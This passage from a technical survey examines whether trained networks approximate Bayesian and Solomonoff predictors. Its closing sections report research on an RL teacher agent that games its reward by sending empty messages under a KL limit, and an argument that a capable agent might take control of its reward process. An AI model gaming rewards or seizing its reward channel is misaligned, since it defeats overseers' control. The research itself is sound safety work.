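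Aswadi and colleagues give a regression example in which the output is y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ plus noise, and the only observation is y = 1 at x = (1, 1). They compare a Gaussian prior over the two weights with a "spike-and-slab" prior, which gives each weight a substantial chance of being at or near zero. Both posteriors have a mean of (0.5, 0.5), so both predict an average output of 0 at x = (1, −1).

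The posteriors nevertheless have different shapes. The Gaussian prior gives a posterior with a single peak, whereas the other prior favours weights near (1, 0) or (0, 1). Its predictions for the new point therefore cluster around 1 and −1, with little probability near their average of 0. Many of the regression experiments in the previous section compared only average predictions, which cannot distinguish these two posteriors. Comparing full predictive distributions would distinguish them here, but for coin flips the predictive distribution for the next flip depends only on the posterior mean.

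### Predictive Monte Carlo

De Finetti's theorem suggests a more direct approach, because a long enough continuation reveals its own value of θ. *Predictive Monte Carlo*, which Aswadi and colleagues apply to transformers like those in the previous section, works as follows:

1. Start with a prompt, or with an empty one.
2. Sample the next symbol from the model's prediction, add it to the sequence, and repeat many times.
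3. Calculate the parameter from the completed sequence, including the prompt. For coin flips, this is the fraction of heads.
4. Repeat the whole procedure many times and collect the results.

With an empty prompt, the collection approximates the model's prior over the parameter. With a non-empty prompt, it approximates the posterior.

Aswadi and colleagues first tested this on a transformer trained on binary sequences, with the probability θ of a 1 drawn uniformly for each sequence. The uniform distribution is Beta(1, 1), where Beta(a, b) has a density proportional to θ^(a−1)(1 − θ)^(b−1). Each 1 in the data adds 1 to a, and each 0 adds 1 to b. A prompt with 5 ones and 27 zeros should therefore give a Beta(6, 28) posterior, with a mean of 0.18 and a standard deviation of 0.064. An ordinary prediction after this prompt would have given only the mean, but the collected values closely followed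 the full posterior. With an empty prompt, they closely followed the uniform prior.

The continuations must be finite, which makes the posterior look too narrow. For an exact Bayesian in this example, the standard deviation would be about 0.057 with continuations of 100 symbols and 0.063 with 1,000.

Aswadi and colleagues then trained transformers on draws from urns, linear regression and Markov chains. For regression, they recovered the weights by least squares, using externally supplied inputs. For Markov chains, they counted transitions. With four or eight training tasks, the recovered priors matched the distribution of those tasks. The method also reproduced the task-diversity threshold and the later return to memorization described in the previous section. For the urns, the recovered posteriors revealed the threshold, but comparing predictions at the same prompt length did not.

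On regression prompts from outside the training distribution, the recovered posterior matched neither the memorizing predictor nor the generalizing one. Aswadi and colleagues do not know whether the transformer's actual posterior differed from both or its predictions were too far from exchangeable for the method to work. They also report that attempts to check the method's conditions on TabPFN, a prior-data fitted network for tables, have been inconclusive because the checks need so many samples.

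Someone also has to choose the parameter in advance. This is easy for coins, but for a language model's response to an ordinary request, nobody knows what to calculate from the continuation. It is unclear whether the method transfers to language models. Falck and colleagues had used a similar procedure to measure language models' uncertainty about a fair coin. The uncertainty of Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly than a Bayesian's as they observed more flips. Another problem is that the method works best with long continuations, where Falck and colleagues found more violations.

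The method would also have trouble supplying the lower bounds that the cautious imitator and the harm guardrail need, because a sample of continuations, like a sample of training runs, usually misses rare hypotheses.

### Chains of guesses

Cognitive scientists developed a different method, *iterated learning*, to find people's priors. A learner sees some data and guesses a hypothesis, the experimenter generates new data from that guess, and the next learner sees only the new data. Suppose each learner samples its guess from the Bayesian posterior. If one guess follows the prior, so does the next, because drawing a hypothesis from the prior, data from that hypothesis, and a new hypothesis from the posterior gives the prior again. Under mild conditions, the distribution of guesses converges to the prior from any starting point.

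Zhu and Griffiths (*Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, 2024) applied this method to GPT-4. To find its prior over men's lifespans, they told it a man's current age and asked how long he would live. They then picked a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan, and asked again. They ran 100 chains of 12 rounds for each task. The resulting distributions resembled those from human experiments, although for several tasks they could compare the two only by eye.

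They also checked whether a recovered prior explained GPT-4's other answers, and it did only a little better than a uniform prior, which gives every value equal weight. For judgements about whether a protein activates a gene, a Bayesian model with the recovered prior had a correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4's answers, compared with 0.85 for the uniform prior. For proteins that suppress a gene, the correlation was 0.79 with the recovered prior and 0.72 with the uniform prior, but the uniform prior had a slightly smaller typical error.

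For coins, the chains ended near heads-probabilities of 0 and 1, so GPT-4 appeared to have a prior that most coins are completely biased. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) showed that a learner without such a prior can produce the same result. A learner that always answers with the observed frequency guesses 0.3 after seeing 3 heads in 10 flips, and the next ten flips then come from a coin with a heads-probability of 0.3. The frequency changes from round to round until a round comes up all heads or all tails, and then it stays fixed. A chain that starts at 3 heads has a 30% chance of ending at all heads, so the final distribution reflects the starting point and not a prior.

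Cui and Yu therefore recommend varying the starting point. GPT-4o-mini's results changed with the starting point, which fits this explanation. The results of Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B did not change, and the two Claude models gave distributions centred near 0.5. For lifespans, all the models they tested ended at similar distributions whatever the starting age. They did not test the original GPT-4, so either explanation could account for its coin result.

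But chains can pass this check without converging to the prior. For example, a learner with a uniform prior might always report its posterior mean, which is (k + 1)/12 after k heads in 10 flips, instead of sampling from the posterior. Its chains would converge to the same distribution from any starting point, but that distribution would have a standard deviation of 0.22, compared with 0.29 for the uniform prior.

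One can also ask a language model to state its prior, but it may not use that prior when it makes predictions. *AutoElicit* (2024) tests this by naming a class of models in the prompt, such as linear models, and fitting that class to the language model's predictions. The fitted parameters give an estimate of the prior it uses, and one can compare this estimate with the stated prior. Like predictive Monte Carlo, this method requires choosing the class in advance, but a large fitting error shows when the language model isn't using that class.

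## Training networks to approximate a universal predictor

A language model's prior is hard to recover because nobody chose it. One can instead choose a prior and train a network on sequences drawn from it. If the hypothesis class included nearly every possible process, realizability would be a mild assumption. Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior over such a class in 1964. It covers every hypothesis a computer program can express and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Researchers call prediction with the resulting mixture *Solomonoff induction*.

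### A mixture over all programs

Suppose we feed a *universal machine*, a computer that can run any program, an endless stream of fair coin flips instead of a program. The machine reads the bits one at a time and prints symbols as it goes, without ever erasing one. A particular program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ), so the probability that the output begins with the sequence x is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

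where the sum runs over the programs p that make the machine print x. As with any mixture, dividing M for the extended sequence by M(x) gives the prediction for the next symbol.

For example, suppose only two programs start by printing four zeros. One is 5 bits long and prints zeros forever, and the other is 12 bits long and switches to ones after the fourth zero. Their weights are 1/32 and 1/4,096, so after four zeros M assigns another zero a probability of 128/129, or about 0.99.

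A program can also represent a random process by using the rest of its input as a source of randomness, so the coin with heads-probability 0.35, which was missing from the drawer in the first section, has positive weight here. This prior, called the *universal prior*, gives a hypothesis a weight of about 2^(−K), where K is the length of its shortest program in bits. By the log(1/w) bound, if the shortest program for the true process is 1,000 bits long, the mixture's total expected extra loss is at most about 1,000 bits, however long the sequence.

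Realizability now requires only that some computable process, possibly a random one, generates the data. Sterkenburg points out that this is still an assumption. To claim that it excludes nothing, one has to believe that nature is computable, which is hard to assess.

The main drawback is that no program can compute M exactly. Some programs run forever without printing another symbol, and there is no general way to identify them in advance.

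### Random programs as training data

Sampling from M is much easier than calculating it, because it only requires running random programs. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) trained networks on such samples. Each random program is a task in the sense used in the earlier section on trained sequence models, so a network minimizes expected log loss by predicting as the mixture over programs does.

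"Learning Universal Predictors" limits the length of the programs, the number of steps each can run and the length of the output so that sampling finishes. These limits define a computable version of M that approaches M as the limits grow. The paper proves that the observed frequencies converge to this bounded prior as the number of samples grows. A network would also converge to it if it could represent the predictor and training could find the right weights, but the paper calls these assumptions unrealistic.

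Their universal machine runs a minimal programming language called BrainPhoque. It has seven instructions, which move a pointer along a tape, raise or lower the number at the pointer, form loops, and copy the current number to the output. The machine skips unmatched loop brackets, so every string of instructions is a valid program. Each program had 200 memory cells, could run for up to 1,000 steps, and could print up to 256 symbols from an alphabet of 17.

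Most random programs print nothing interesting. Grau-Moya and colleagues therefore made some instructions more likely than others in certain contexts, which increased the yield of interesting programs by a factor of 137. They prove that the prior stays universal after such changes under mild conditions, mainly that the probabilities are computable and that every possible start of a program keeps a positive probability.

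"Learning Universal Predictors" reports training five architectures in three sizes each: transformers, LSTMs, plain recurrent networks, and recurrent networks with a stack or a tape as extra memory. The largest transformer had six layers. Training took 500,000 steps of Adam on batches of 128 sequences, or at most 64 million sequences. If the programming language's seven instructions were equally likely, a particular program of ten instructions would appear about once in 282 million draws, so most programs of that length would never appear. Biased sampling changes these numbers, but long programs remain rare. The network's predictions for them therefore depend on how it generalizes from shorter programs, which depends on the inductive bias of its training.

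### How the networks compared with exact predictors

An exact comparison was possible only for binary sequences in which the probability of a 1 depends on the last few bits. How many bits matter can depend on their values. For example, the probability might depend only on the last bit if that bit is 0, but also on the bit before it if the last bit is 1. The Context Tree Weighting algorithm computes the exact Bayesian mixture over sources that generate such sequences.

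On 6,000 test sequences of 256 bits, the largest transformer matched the Context Tree Weighting mixture and the largest LSTM came close. Smaller networks did worse. On sequences of 1,024 bits, four times the training length, the LSTMs did best and the transformers failed. This is good evidence that networks can approximate a mixture over many limited-memory sources. But Context Tree Weighting is not universal over all programs, so the comparison doesn't test whether networks can approximate the universal prior.

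Grau-Moya and colleagues also trained networks on 15 algorithmic tasks at once, including arithmetic and reversing strings. The largest transformer clearly performed best at the training length, but transformers again failed on longer sequences.

Nobody can calculate the exact mixture for the random programs, so Grau-Moya and colleagues used an upper bound on its loss. They took the program that generated each sequence, removed redundant instructions, and used minus the logarithm of the resulting program's prior probability as the bound. The mixture's loss cannot be higher than this, because that program is one term in the mixture's sum. All the networks had a lower loss than the bound, although they were never given the programs. But the paper describes the bound as loose. Many other programs may print the same sequence, so a network could beat the bound and still be far from the mixture.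 The networks did worse on sequences from longer programs, as one would expect.

The networks trained on random programs were also tested on the other two kinds of data. Transformers transferred best to the algorithmic tasks, with a small increase in accuracy, and LSTMs to the binary sequences. Both comparisons were with a predictor that gives every symbol the same probability. A predictor that only counted symbols might also beat this baseline, so the results show some transfer but little about how universal it is.

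Young and Witbrock (2024), in *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction*, note that the transformers used a fixed code for each position and had never seen the codes for positions beyond 256, which may explain why they failed on longer sequences.

### Prediction as compression

A predictor's log loss in bits almost exactly equals the length of the file that a compression program could produce using its predictions. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, use this connection to give a broader account of the experiments. They argue that, if the training data is rich enough, training a network to predict the next symbol across many tasks implicitly trains it to find short descriptions of new data, which amounts to approximate Bayesian inference about the task. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*,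 summarize the ideal case, in which a predictor with a universal prior favours simple computational explanations while still averaging over all that fit the data. They note that extending this account to imperfectly trained networks is an important open problem, and the next section covers their results on it.

Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, show two practical limits of the account. First, large pretrained models compress data well, but they do worse than standard compression programs once the size of their weights is included. The weights have to be counted if we want to say that a model has found a short description of the data, because the description can't be decoded without the model. Second, the small transformers they trained on text, images and audio could compress several kinds of data well, but generally transferred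 poorly to kinds they had not seen in training, whereas a universal predictor would not need training on each kind. They note that large models transfer better.

### Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction

Solomonoff induction predicts a single sequence, whereas a language model trains on many separate documents. We could join the documents into one sequence, but a Solomonoff predictor would then look for patterns in their order, which may be arbitrary. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) instead starts with a prior over universal machines, each of which has its own universal prior over documents. After each document, it multiplies each machine's weight by the probability that machine assigned to the document.

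Suppose two machines start with equal weights, and the first gives a document 2^10 times the probability that the second does. The odds are then about 1,000 to one in favour of the first, and after ten such documents they are 2^100 to one. Training on a dataset therefore works like choosing a machine on which that kind of document has a short program.

Young proves that the predictor's total extra loss on a dataset is at most minus the logarithm of the prior weight of whatever generated the documents. If this weight is 2^(−10,000), the extra loss over a million documents is at most 10,000 bits, an average of 0.01 bits per document. The proof is the same as for the ordinary loss bound, with whole documents in place of symbols.

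This scheme separates the two learners we have distinguished throughout. Updating the weights of the machines corresponds to training, and predicting within a document corresponds to in-context learning. The scheme is an ideal to compare networks with, not a description of one. Young also proves that on a single sequence it is equivalent to ordinary Solomonoff induction, so it can't be computed either. The paper reports no experiments.

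### Do language models already resemble a universal predictor?

The experiments with random programs support the claim that training on synthetic data can move a network towards a bounded universal predictor. Young and Witbrock propose the much stronger hypothesis that transformer language models trained on ordinary text already resemble one. They also suggest that transformers resemble Solomonoff induction more closely than other sequence predictors do.

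Part of the argument is that some neural networks can in principle run any program. That claim is about which functions a network can represent, not how much weight each program gets. The standard constructions also need unlimited numerical precision or unlimited width.

Young and Witbrock suggest that a network could represent a mixture of programs by averaging the weights of networks that run each program. But averaging weights is different from averaging predictions. Suppose a network computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x. Swapping its two hidden neurons gives another network that also computes x, but averaging the two networks' weights gives a network with all zero weights, which always outputs 0. Young and Witbrock point out another difficulty: an averaged network would have to track the states of many programs in the same neurons.

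Young and Witbrock also consider evidence against the hypothesis. Transformers trained on tasks that need different kinds of memory generalized well on tasks that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, and worse on tasks that need more memory. They therefore suggest weaker hypotheses, such as that transformers resemble a mixture over machines simpler than general-purpose computers. This seems more plausible to me, and the class of simpler machines might also be easier to describe. But it would exclude any process that needs more memory than these machines have, so realizability would again be a substantial assumption.

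Later work has done little to settle the question. According to Young, *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) found that transformers improved more when fine-tuned on examples they had predicted badly than on examples they had predicted well. Young's explanation is that a less probable document lowers every machine's weight more. But the predictions change only if the machines disagree about the document's probability. If they all gave it the same tiny probability, every weight would shrink by the same factor and the predictions would stay the same. In any case, gradient descent on log loss tends to make larger changes after bad predictions, so a model that does not resemble Solomonoff induction could show the same pattern.

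*Understanding is Compression* (2024) claims that large models make it possible to bypass the uncomputable universal prior, because a fully trained model converges to the Bayes-optimal predictor. But that predictor is optimal for the model's training distribution. For a model trained on text, it is a mixture over whatever produces text, and this mixture may give no weight to most programs. The comparison remains disputed, as the title of *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) shows.

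The universal prior includes processes in which order matters, so the failures of exchangeability in the previous section don't help to determine whether trained networks approximate a universal predictor.

### Does SGD approximate Solomonoff induction?

Young and Witbrock's separate hypothesis about SGD concerns the training process. They cite the *lottery ticket hypothesis*, which holds that a randomly initialized network contains small subnetworks that could do about as well as the whole network if trained alone. They infer that random networks contain something close to every program, and that training increases the weight of the relevant ones. This inference goes well beyond the lottery ticket hypothesis, which is about subnetworks that still need training.

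*Binarized Neural Networks Converge Toward Algorithmic Simplicity* (2025) presents evidence that training acts as a kind of compression in networks with binary values. Even if this holds generally, a tendency towards simple solutions is only one feature of Solomonoff induction. Solomonoff induction also requires a mixture that gives every computable hypothesis a weight of at least about 2^(−K), where K is the hypothesis's Kolmogorov complexity.

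The results in earlier sections count against the idea that trained networks approximate a universal predictor. The bound on random networks' simplicity bias is only an upper bound, and fully connected networks have trouble learning even the very short program that copies their input. Bushnaq's second conjecture would supply the lower bound for some architectures, but it is unproven. SGD also doesn't sample exactly from the network's own posterior, let alone from a universal one.

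### Putnam's argument

In 1963, Hilary Putnam argued that no computable inductive method can eventually detect every computable pattern. He was criticizing the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's attempt to construct a formal logic of induction. The proof uses the adversary from earlier sections, which always prints a symbol the predictor rated unlikely.

Solomonoff's mixture seems to come close to avoiding this. We can approximate M(x) from below by running more and more programs for longer and longer, and adding the weight of each one that prints x. The approximation never has to go back down. But a prediction is a ratio of two such numbers, and the ratio can go up or down as both approximations improve. Sterkenburg gives a short proof that we cannot approximate the predictions from below either:

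1. Assume that we can. Print ones, and keep improving the approximation until it shows that the predictor gives another one a probability above 0.5.
2. Print a zero instead.
3. Go back to printing ones and repeat forever.

Step 1 always ends, because the predictor would eventually predict more ones if the ones continued. The result is a computable sequence that the predictor gets wrong infinitely often. This contradicts the theorem that the predictor converges on every computable sequence, so the assumption is false.

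Anyone who uses an approximation also has to eventually stop improving it and make a prediction. If the stopping rule is computable, the resulting predictor is too, and Putnam's adversary defeats it.

When the predictor is a network trained on random programs, the adversary doesn't need to store the weights. Its program could contain the training code and the random seeds, repeat the training, and then run the network. That program might be fairly short, yet the network would lose at least one bit per symbol forever on the sequence the program generates. Such a sequence is unlikely to arise unless someone constructs it, so the argument counts more against a claim of universality than against relying on the network for everyday predictions.

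### The choice of machine

A program's length depends on the machine that runs it. In the two-program example, another machine might have a built-in 3-bit command for printing four zeros and then ones. If the program for endless zeros is still 5 bits long, the probability of a fifth zero falls from 0.99 to 0.2.

The usual reply is the *invariance theorem*, but its guarantee can be weak for short sequences. Any universal machine can run an interpreter for any other, so the lengths of the shortest programs for a sequence on the two machines differ by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the sequence. If the interpreter is 1,000 bits long, the difference is negligible over a billion symbols. But the sequences in the experiments had at most 256 symbols from an alphabet of 17. A predictor that gives every symbol the same probability has a total log loss of only about 1,046 bits on a 256-symbol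 sequence, so a constant of 1,000 bits would make the guarantee almost useless.

Sterkenburg adds that for any particular sequence, one can choose two machines that make the difference as large as one likes. Two predictors based on different machines will still converge to the same predictions, with probability one, on data from a computable process. But the philosopher Neth points out that this reply is in tension with the reply that we can always use a computable approximation, because approximations with finite limits lose the guarantee of convergence, so two of them may disagree forever.

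Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction makes the choice of universal machine less arbitrary by reweighting machines according to the data. It still requires a prior over machines, and its loss bound depends on that prior. The problem is worse for agents. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors show that a bad choice can permanently ruin an agent's behaviour.

### Does calling a predictor universal justify it?

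Sterkenburg also doubts that simplicity explains why Solomonoff induction works. The same predictors can be written as mixtures with other weights, or as the output of a universal machine whose input bits are not fair coin flips, which makes the link between short programs and high probability unclear. The predictions are guaranteed to converge because the mixture gives every computable hypothesis some weight.

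Grau-Moya and colleagues prove a closely related result, which they take to show that they can favour interesting programs without losing universality. The result also supports Sterkenburg's objection, because it means that universality hardly restricts which programs a prior favours.

His objection is even stronger for computable predictors. Any predictor corresponds to a code that gives shorter descriptions to sequences the predictor assigns higher probability, so it has a simplicity bias relative to that code. The sticky predictor from the first section, for example, has a simplicity bias if simple means having few changes between heads and tails. Similarly, for any computable predictor, one can choose a universal machine and finite limits that make it count as an approximation of Solomonoff induction. The claim that a language model approximates Solomonoff induction is therefore testable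 only if someone specifies the machine and the limits in advance, as Grau-Moya and colleagues did for their networks.

Sterkenburg applies this to the finding of Mingard and colleagues that random networks favour functions with low Lempel-Ziv complexity. He accepts that the match with a particular compression method may be important, but sees little use in treating this bias as a stand-in for the universal prior. He thinks it would be more helpful to ask which kinds of data the bias suits.

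### What a bounded version can guarantee

Defenders of Solomonoff induction can reply that nobody needs a predictor for every computable sequence. If the mixture includes only programs with fixed limits on length, running time and output, it is computable, and its loss bound still holds for each of those programs.

Putnam's argument doesn't refute this narrower claim. On a binary sequence of n symbols, the adversary makes the mixture lose at least n bits. But if a program of ℓ bits within the limits prints the sequence, the mixture loses at most ℓ bits. The adversary's program must therefore either be at least as long as the sequence or break one of the limits. It will usually exceed the time limit, because it has to run the mixture itself.

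With this reply, the universal prior loses its main attraction, because realizability is again a substantial assumption. The data must come from a program that is short and fast enough, and a limit of 1,000 steps and 200 memory cells excludes most processes people would want to predict. Grau-Moya and colleagues also concede that their machine doesn't necessarily give high probability to tasks that people care about, whereas text written by people is much closer to those tasks. They suggest changing the distribution of programs to suit human purposes, or mixing program-generated data with existing datasets. Sterkenburg would say that any argument for a particular machine, distribution or set of limits is an argument for a particular inductive bias.

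I think he is right, but for proving a theorem, a describable prior matters more than a universal one. The bounded prior is describable because anyone can state its class and calculate a lower bound on the weight of any program in it. With fair coin flips as input, a 40-bit program has a weight of at least 2^(−40), or about one in a trillion. Nobody can currently describe the prior of a model trained on text this way. The lower bound applies to the exact mixture, but a trained network may give the program's output a much lower probability, especially if the program never came up in training.

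## How much of a Bayesian guarantee survives approximation

Most theorems in the second section assume a predictor that computes the Bayesian mixture exactly. No trained network does, but some come close. Agarwal and colleagues' small transformer differed from the exact mixture by about 0.0012 bits per prediction, or roughly 0.02 bits over 20 predictions. In October 2026, Li and Teng proved that such a small error weakens guarantees about average performance only slightly, but can greatly weaken guarantees about individual tasks.

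### The cost in a rare environment

Let ξ be the exact mixture, ρ the trained model, and η the total KL divergence between them over a whole sequence, in bits. By the log-loss identity from the section on trained sequence models, η also equals the model's expected total loss per sequence on the training distribution minus the lowest possible loss.

Li and Teng measure accuracy by cumulative squared error. At each step, they square the difference between the true and predicted probability of every possible symbol and add up the squares. They then sum over all steps, averaging over the histories that the true environment produces. If that environment has prior weight w, the exact mixture's error is at most 0.69 · log₂(1/w). For the approximate model, they prove that

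error ≤ 1.10 · (log₂(1/w) + η/w).

The approximate model's bound depends on the prior weight w itself as well as on its logarithm. Suppose w is 2^(−20), about one in a million, and η is 0.01. The exact mixture's error is at most about 14. For the approximate model, the logarithm contributes 20 and η/w contributes 10,486, so the bound is about 11,500. Another theorem in the paper lowers this to about 7,900. The bound on log loss rises from 20 bits for the exact mixture to about 16,600 bits for the approximate model.

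The bound is also tight up to a constant factor. The proof spoils a model's predictions only after a beginning, or *prefix*, that is rare in training. For example:

1. Suppose there are 2^20 equally likely environments. Each prints its own 20-bit code and then zeros forever.
2. The exact mixture predicts every bit of the code at 50:50. After the code, only one environment fits, so the mixture predicts zeros with certainty.
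3. Now take a model that copies the mixture everywhere except after one particular code, where it predicts the next 10,485 symbols at 50:50.
4. That code begins one training sequence in 2^20, and each spoiled prediction then costs one bit. The model's η is therefore 10,485/2^20, or about 0.01.
5. In the environment with that code, all the spoiled predictions occur, and each has a squared error of 1/2.

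In that environment, the mixture's total error is 10, all from the code, while the model's is about 5,250. The two make identical predictions in every other environment.

Li and Teng prove that the same thing happens with a universal prior. For infinitely many computable environments, the error can be of order η · 2^K, where K is the length of the environment's shortest program, so each extra bit can double the error. If the 40-bit program from the previous section has the minimum weight given there, w = 2^(−40), η must be below about 4 × 10^(−11) bits to keep η/w smaller than log₂(1/w), which is 40 bits.

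The theorem shows that a model with low training loss can fail in this way, not that training will produce such a model. Errors plausibly concentrate in rare tasks, since training gives little feedback there. Li and Teng cite earlier findings that when a small model learns to copy a large one, its average performance can improve while its performance on rare classes gets worse. Their paper is a preprint, and they disclose that they drafted the proofs with AI tools, then checked and revised them. The example above, at least, is simple enough to verify by hand.

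### Averages and changes of prior

Averaged over environments under the training prior, the model's extra error is at most 0.69η, or 0.007 when η is 0.01. In the example it is 0.005, because the error of about 5,240 occurs in one environment out of 2^20. The general proof uses the fact that any model's average squared error equals the mixture's average error plus the model's squared distance from the mixture.

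This explains how a model can do very well on a benchmark and still fail completely at some task. A test with 10,000 tasks drawn from the training prior would have only about a 1% chance of including the spoiled environment.

In practice, people use a model on a different mix of tasks from the one in training. Suppose that no task is more than C times as probable in use as it was in training. Li and Teng then bound the average extra error, compared with a mixture that uses the new probabilities, by

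0.69 · (√(log₂ C) + √(Cη))².

| C | Bound for the exact mixture | Bound for a model with η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 28 |
| 2^20 | 13.9 | 7,900 |

When C = 10, most of the bound comes from the change of prior, which affects even an exact mixture, but when C = 2^20, nearly all of it comes from the approximation.

The formula also suggests that training more on important rare tasks would reduce the problem. Raising one task's share of the training data from 2^(−20) to 1% lowers the bound on its error from 7,900 to about 9, provided the new model is again within 0.01 bits of its mixture. This helps only with tasks that someone has identified as needing more data.

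Li and Teng also consider training on the average square of a sequence's log loss, which penalizes large losses more heavily. The bound then contains the square root of η/w, which would be about 100 instead of 10,486 for the same η. However, η now measures the excess in the squared loss, the bound gains a term that grows with the logarithm of the sequence's length, and the model no longer approximates the mixture.

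All these results assume that η is known, which is hard to establish from a finite training set. A model may give zero probability to something that never occurred in its training data, which makes η infinite. Li and Teng show that the part of the average squared error due to limited data shrinks exponentially with the number of training sequences, but the rate in their proof depends on the square of the probability of the least likely sequence. If that probability is one in a million, the bound becomes useful only with more than 500 billion training sequences. Real models may well do better than the theorem guarantees.

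### Agents choose which predictions matter

An agent can bring about histories that a passive predictor would rarely encounter. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) explains that an exact Bayesian predictor still converges for the actions the agent takes, because predicting their results reduces to ordinary sequence prediction. But if the predictor is approximate, the agent's policy may lead to the histories where the predictor makes errors.

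Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, extends Li and Teng's theorem to this case. Let κ be the largest factor by which the agent's policy makes any history and next action more likely than they were in training. The error in an environment of weight w is then at most of order

log(1/w) + κη/w.

For example, an action might have probability 0.01 in training, while the deployed agent always takes it. The response then shows which environment the agent is in. If that environment has weight 2^(−20), the action and environment occur together about once in 100 million training episodes. In deployment, the action is certain whenever the agent is in that environment. With η = 0.01, a more exact form of the bound rises from 7,900 to about 730,000. Suwandi proves that the rarity of the action and the rarity of the environment multiply for infinitely many computable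 environments under a universal prior.

A low prior weight on the true environment doesn't always multiply the approximation error. If nothing the agent has seen before a prediction distinguishes that environment from the others, only κ matters. The prior weight matters to the extent that the history has already provided evidence for the true environment.

Low prediction error also doesn't guarantee good decisions. In one of Suwandi's examples, the training data include only a safe action that pays off half the time. The model predicts that chance perfectly, so η = 0. But it gives an untried action a 10% chance of paying off, when the true chance is 90%, so the agent never tries it. If the model instead overestimated the untried action, the error would lead the agent to choose it. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors cause similar behaviour, but in Suwandi's example the prior can be perfect.

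For an agent whose total reward lies between 0 and 1, Suwandi bounds the error in the predicted value of a policy by

δ + √(0.35 · cη).

Here δ is the probability that the agent reaches some situation more than c times as often as training did. With η = 0.01, the square root is 0.19 for c = 10 and 0.59 for c = 100. Above about c = 290, the bound is useless. The bound also applies only to the average over environments, so an agent can satisfy it and still choose badly in a particular one.

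The same problem arises in planning. The planner in *Skill-JEPA* (2026) chooses among learned "skills" by predicting their results. If it proposes skills that were rare in the predictor's training data, the predictions become unreliable, and so does the ranking of plans. *Skill-JEPA* therefore makes the planner's first proposals follow the same distribution as the skills in training. At first, this keeps κ small but also limits how far the planner can depart from the training data.

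Approximation can also affect when a cautious agent asks for help. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) propose a pessimistic Bayesian agent that hands control to a mentor when its predicted value meets a certain condition. Suwandi shows that a more conservative threshold can ensure that an approximate agent defers whenever the ideal one would, within a finite horizon. But the error after a particular history can be as large as η divided by that history's probability in training, so a history that came up once in a million episodes could have an error of a million times η.

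### Staying close to a Bayesian imitator

Even an exact Bayesian mixture may fail to constrain an agent that searches for high reward. Developers often train a language model to predict text, then use *reinforcement learning* to adjust it toward outputs that earn more reward. They usually penalize or limit its KL divergence from the original model. The original model imitates people, so an agent that stays close to it should avoid things people would never do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that this constraint can fail to prevent such behavior when the original model is a Bayesian imitator.

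Part of the problem is that an agent can be close to the imitator but far from the person. Suppose a person never presses a button, and the imitator presses it with probability 0.005. The imitator loses only 0.007 bits per decision when it predicts the person. An agent that presses the button as often as the imitator has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person.

The main theorem concerns new situations. It assumes that the imitator uses a universal prior, and the proof goes as follows:

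1. Take any hypothesis about the person's behaviour. Write a second hypothesis that agrees with it until some event that has never happened before, and then follows a policy that earns nearly the highest possible reward.
2. The second program has to describe the event, the reward and how much reward to aim for. If this takes Δ extra bits, its prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the first.
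3. The two hypotheses make the same predictions until the event, so no amount of earlier data changes the odds between them.
4. Once the event happens, the imitator therefore gives at least a fraction 2^(−Δ) of its probability to the reward-seeking policy. An agent that switches to this policy has a total KL divergence of at most Δ bits from the imitator, however long it keeps going.

Giving every simple hypothesis a positive weight protects a predictor, but here it also allows an agent to behave badly. If Δ were 100 bits, an allowance of 0.01 bits per token (a word or part of a word) would add up to all of Δ over 10,000 tokens. More data on the person helps only by making the simplest unprecedented event more complex. Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

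The theorem matters for safety only if policies that earn nearly the maximum reward are dangerous. Cohen and colleagues argue that this is plausible for a capable agent in the real world, because it might get the most reward by taking control of the process that provides it.

### Looking for the effect in a language model

To see whether a real model behaves this way, Cohen and colleagues used Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. They set up a conversation in which Mixtral played a student and a reinforcement-learning agent played a teacher. The agent got more reward when a separate model rated the student's replies as more positive. They capped the agent's total KL divergence from Mixtral over a 256-token conversation at either 10 or 20 nats.

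The agent, acting as the teacher, learned to send empty messages, which usually led to empty replies and a neutral score of 0.5. With a budget of 20 nats, it used much of the budget on its first few empty messages, and staying silent after that used very little more. With 10 nats, it stayed silent less consistently. When GPT-3.5 compared conversations, it rated plain Mixtral's teaching above the 10-nat agent's in 85% of cases and above the 20-nat agent's in 89%.

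A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to a probability of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations would have a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. They infer that the agent was further from human behaviour than from Mixtral, as the theory predicts, although they didn't measure its distance from the real data.

The experiment supports the claim that an agent needs little divergence from a predictor to push it into a simple pattern that people would rarely follow. With the same limit on total divergence, the agent was silent at least as often in longer conversations, even though its average divergence per token was smaller. Developers therefore have a practical reason to limit the total divergence instead of the average.

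This result is weaker evidence that Mixtral resembles a Bayesian with a universal prior. Language models tend to continue any repeated pattern, so several kinds of predictor could assign high probability to continued silence. Silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its reward, and Cohen and colleagues concede that they didn't test whether high-reward policies are simple in general.

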